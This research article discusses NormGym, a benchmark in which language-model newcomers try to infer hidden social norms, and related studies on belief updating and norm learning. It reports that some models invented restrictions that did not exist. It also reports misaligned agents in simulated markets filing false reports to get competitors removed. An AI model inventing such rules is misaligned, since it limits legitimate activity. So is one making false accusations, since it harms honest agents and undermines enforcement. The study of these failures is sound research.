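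The model's beliefs improved most after its own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied. Most human players reported relying on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

An ideal learner would show part of the models' pattern too. A newcomer that acts on its current belief expects no penalty, so a penalty means that the belief is wrong or incomplete. When another agent is penalized, the newcomer's belief may already predict it, leaving little to revise. Compliant moves are so common that each one should change a belief only slightly. But those changes should add up, and in at least one case they did not.

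### A belief that survived 173 counterexamples

From step 40 until step 96 of one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's hypothesis was that agents must not move when they are within six squares of an agent from another group. During that time, other agents made 173 such moves in front of it, about three per step, and none received a red cross. The model revised its hypothesis only when one of its own moves drew a penalty.

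In NormGym every violation draws a penalty, so a single unpunished move was enough to refute the belief. The instructions explain what a red cross means but don't promise that every violation gets one, so the model might have assumed that enforcement was lax. Suppose it thought that the community punished only one violation in ten. If the norm existed, the probability of seeing 173 violations and no penalties would be

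0.9^173 ≈ 0.000000012

or about 1 in 80 million. Without the norm, the absence of penalties for these moves is just what one would expect. Even a learner that began 99% sure of the norm should have thought it less likely than not after 44 unpunished moves, which took about 15 steps.

The calculation assumes that the community decides independently whether to punish each violation. A learner could also keep the belief by supposing that the rule applies only to newcomers, since other agents' moves would then be no evidence against it. But the model stated its belief about agents in general, and it was asked for the norm that the group was following.

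### Poor inference or a poor memory

In this example, the system of model, instructions and memory failed to use the evidence, but the example doesn't show which part caused the failure.

The memory that Li and colleagues gave the models favours first-hand experience. It holds the ten most recent steps, with everyone's positions, the newcomer's action and reasoning, and whether the newcomer was penalised. It also keeps up to five older steps at which the newcomer broke the norm. Other agents' penalties appear only as red crosses in the current image, and are lost at the next step unless the model mentions them in its reasoning or belief. The newcomer's own penalty also appears in the prompt text, so the model doesn't have to spot it in the image. Some of the difference between first-hand and second-hand learning may therefore come from how the researchers recorded the evidence.

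Limited memory is a weaker excuse for the 173 moves. A Bayesian learner doesn't need to remember old observations, because its posterior reflects them. The model received its last belief and confidence at every step, and could have lowered the confidence a little each time agents moved near one another unpunished. Even a learner that kept only the last ten steps would have had about 30 such moves. If one violation in ten is punished, the probability that all 30 go unpunished is 4%. However, the recorded positions alone don't show that those moves went unpunished, so the model would have had to note this itself.

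Other experiments suggest that language models also have trouble with belief updating itself. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs within a conversation. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found updates that resembled Bayesian ones but gave too little weight to older evidence. In the strategic games of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models' updates moved further from the Bayesian ideal as play went on, which could lead them to keep outdated hypotheses. That would fit the NormGym result, in which beliefs stopped improving after 50 steps.

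Claude Opus 5, the best model in NormGym, seems to update its beliefs cautiously outside NormGym too. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), sixteen pieces of evidence multiplied its odds on the right answer by about 1.4 on average, compared with 2.7 for the model whose odds rose most. A small change can be the right response to weak evidence, so this doesn't prove that Claude Opus 5 updates too little.

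### Learning from precedent in group chats

If poor records explain much of the failure, models should learn more from other people's behaviour when they are given all of it as text. Two benchmarks based on group chats provide some evidence.

Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026, *LoSoNA*) showed models a conversation whose members followed an unstated norm, such as answering yes-or-no questions with a single word. The model then wrote the next message. Nobody in the conversation broke the norm or received a sanction, so the only evidence was other people's compliance. With ordinary instructions, Claude Fable 5 followed the norm in 47.4% of the 38 scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 36.8%. When the instructions mentioned that a repeated local pattern or norm might be relevant, these figures rose to 81.6% and 84.2%.

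Some models can therefore learn a lot from compliance alone if the record is complete and they are told to look for a norm. The hint helped most of the other six models less, and one did worse with it. The Gemini result also needs some caution because a Gemini model judged the answers. A missing hint can't explain the NormGym results, since NormGym's instructions already told the models to infer the norm. The chat norms were also familiar kinds of behaviour, such as being brief or not apologising, which are easier to guess than a bent queue.

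*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) added sanctions. Its simulated chat members follow a hidden norm and react when the tested model breaks it. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the norm in a smaller share of later actions when more examples of it had come before their first breach. The correlations were modest, at −0.33 and −0.24 respectively. The same pattern could arise without learning if some norms come naturally to a model, because it would break those norms late and rarely. But four open-weight models showed no such correlation in the same scenarios, which makes it more plausible that the two stronger models did some real learning.

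Even so, average compliance across the six models was only 64% when the group used formal forms of address, compared with 99% when it used informal ones. The models behaved as if they had a strong prior for informality that a few turns of conversation could not outweigh.

Neither chat benchmark separates inference from memory in NormGym itself. Rerunning NormGym with every agent's penalties listed in the text memory would test this more directly. If second-hand evidence then changed beliefs much more, its weaker effect in the original runs would be due mainly to what the memory recorded.

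### Surplus rules and misleading habits

The models that learned most of the norms also inferred rules that did not exist. Claude Opus 5 often ended with four or more rules where there was only one. Of the rules in its final beliefs, 43% were unsupported additions and 29% repeated its instructions, such as avoiding collisions. For one queue norm, it described the bend correctly but added an exit route and several areas that agents supposedly had to keep clear. Oldenburg and Tan's orchard learner also inferred nonexistent rules.

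Joint success hardly penalises a model for inferring rules that don't exist. Someone who needlessly avoids a corner of the café can still order, leave and break no rule. An extra rule lowers the score only if it keeps the newcomer from a goal or leads it into a violation, so a model can score well with quite inaccurate beliefs about the community's rules.

The model could also score well by copying the other agents, because they all obey the norm in the test episodes. To check for this, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents a habit unrelated to the norm. In some runs they all used the same exit, and in others they paused after every step. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm.

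Both failures involved a door that nobody was allowed to use. In one, the model attributed the pauses to rules about queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door. The test covers only norms the model had already mastered, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a norm is hard to find. Wynn and colleagues' results are more concerning, because their models did copy meaningless habits.

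### Training a small model to learn norms

Li and colleagues then tried to train Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open-weight model, to be normatively competent. They used 33 of the norms for training and kept the other 17 for testing. Each test norm was closely related to norms in the training set, such as a ban on a different door. They compared four exercises: picking the norm from a list, choosing a compliant action, judging whether another agent's move broke the norm, and a mixture of the last two.

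Before training, the model's joint success rate on the 17 test norms was zero. The mixed exercise raised it the most, to 13.7% (7 of 51 episodes). The other three exercises produced two, one and zero successes.

The model had learned the exercises themselves much better than this. Training it to judge other agents' moves raised its accuracy on new norms from 53.4% to 79.9%, where guessing would give 50%. *BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) found a similar gap in untrained models. Larger models were better at inferring hidden quantities, but this did not reliably improve their predictions.

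The prompts in the exercises contained the history of the episode, including the sanctions the model had seen. The improvement in judging shows that even a small model can learn to use such a record. But in the full game, the trained models still hardly changed their beliefs after watching others. This result doesn't show how much the same training would improve a large model.

### What the café leaves out

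NormGym has one norm at a time, and that norm never changes. Penalties are immediate and completely reliable, and scripts control the other agents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real communities have noisy feedback, members who behave differently from one another, and several norms that may change.

Most of these simplifications make learning easier. A red cross is unmistakable, whereas people often express disapproval indirectly, and a model can't learn from disapproval it misses. In SCENE, models apologised, changed their tone or otherwise backed down after 80% of direct criticisms but only 61% of mocking ones.

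NormGym's arbitrary norms make learning harder than it often is in real life. Somebody who has worked in five libraries can rely on that experience when starting at a sixth, as a learner with a hierarchical prior does. NormGym deliberately removes most of this help, so a model that fails there might still learn the norms of a real café, where most norms resemble those of other cafés.

### When agents misuse enforcement

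A newcomer among other AI agents may also have to deal with dishonest sanctions, which can occur among people too.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (July 2026), Ye and Steinhardt ran simulations in which half the agents were well behaved and half were misaligned. In some runs, they made agents misaligned by training them on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulation. In simulated markets for social media posts and chatbot services, these agents filed many false reports against competitors. As a result, the simplest enforcement system, which removes any agent another agent reports, eliminated well-behaved agents nearly as fast as misaligned ones.

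In a third simulation, agents fished from a shared lake, and the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Overfishing by others reduced its catch, so it had a selfish reason to report the real offenders. How much a newcomer can learn from a sanction therefore depends partly on what the accuser could gain from the accusation.

If a system removes compliant agents as often as rule-breakers, a removal has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of a norm. A learner with the settings of Cranefield and colleagues would still multiply the odds of a matching norm by 98 after each removal. Two false reports against agents doing the same harmless thing would raise the odds that a norm forbade it by a factor of about 9,600. If agents tended to report whoever was winning, the learner could conclude that whatever made the winners successful was against the rules.

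Ye and Steinhardt reduced the damage by keeping a record of each accuser. One of their systems estimates an agent's reliability as

(2 + confirmed reports) / (3 + confirmed reports + rejected reports)

Each agent's reliability score starts at 0.67 and falls to 0.33 after three rejected reports. Reports from agents with poor records count for less, so the system needs more of them before it investigates. A stricter version, which penalizes each further false report more than the one before, ranked in the top two of five systems in 11 of 12 settings.

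A norm learner could weigh sanctions in the same way, using a separate rate of unfounded punishment for each punisher instead of one for the whole community. But the enforcement system can check a report against norms it already knows, whereas a newcomer would have to use the same accusations to learn both which acts are forbidden and which accusers are honest.
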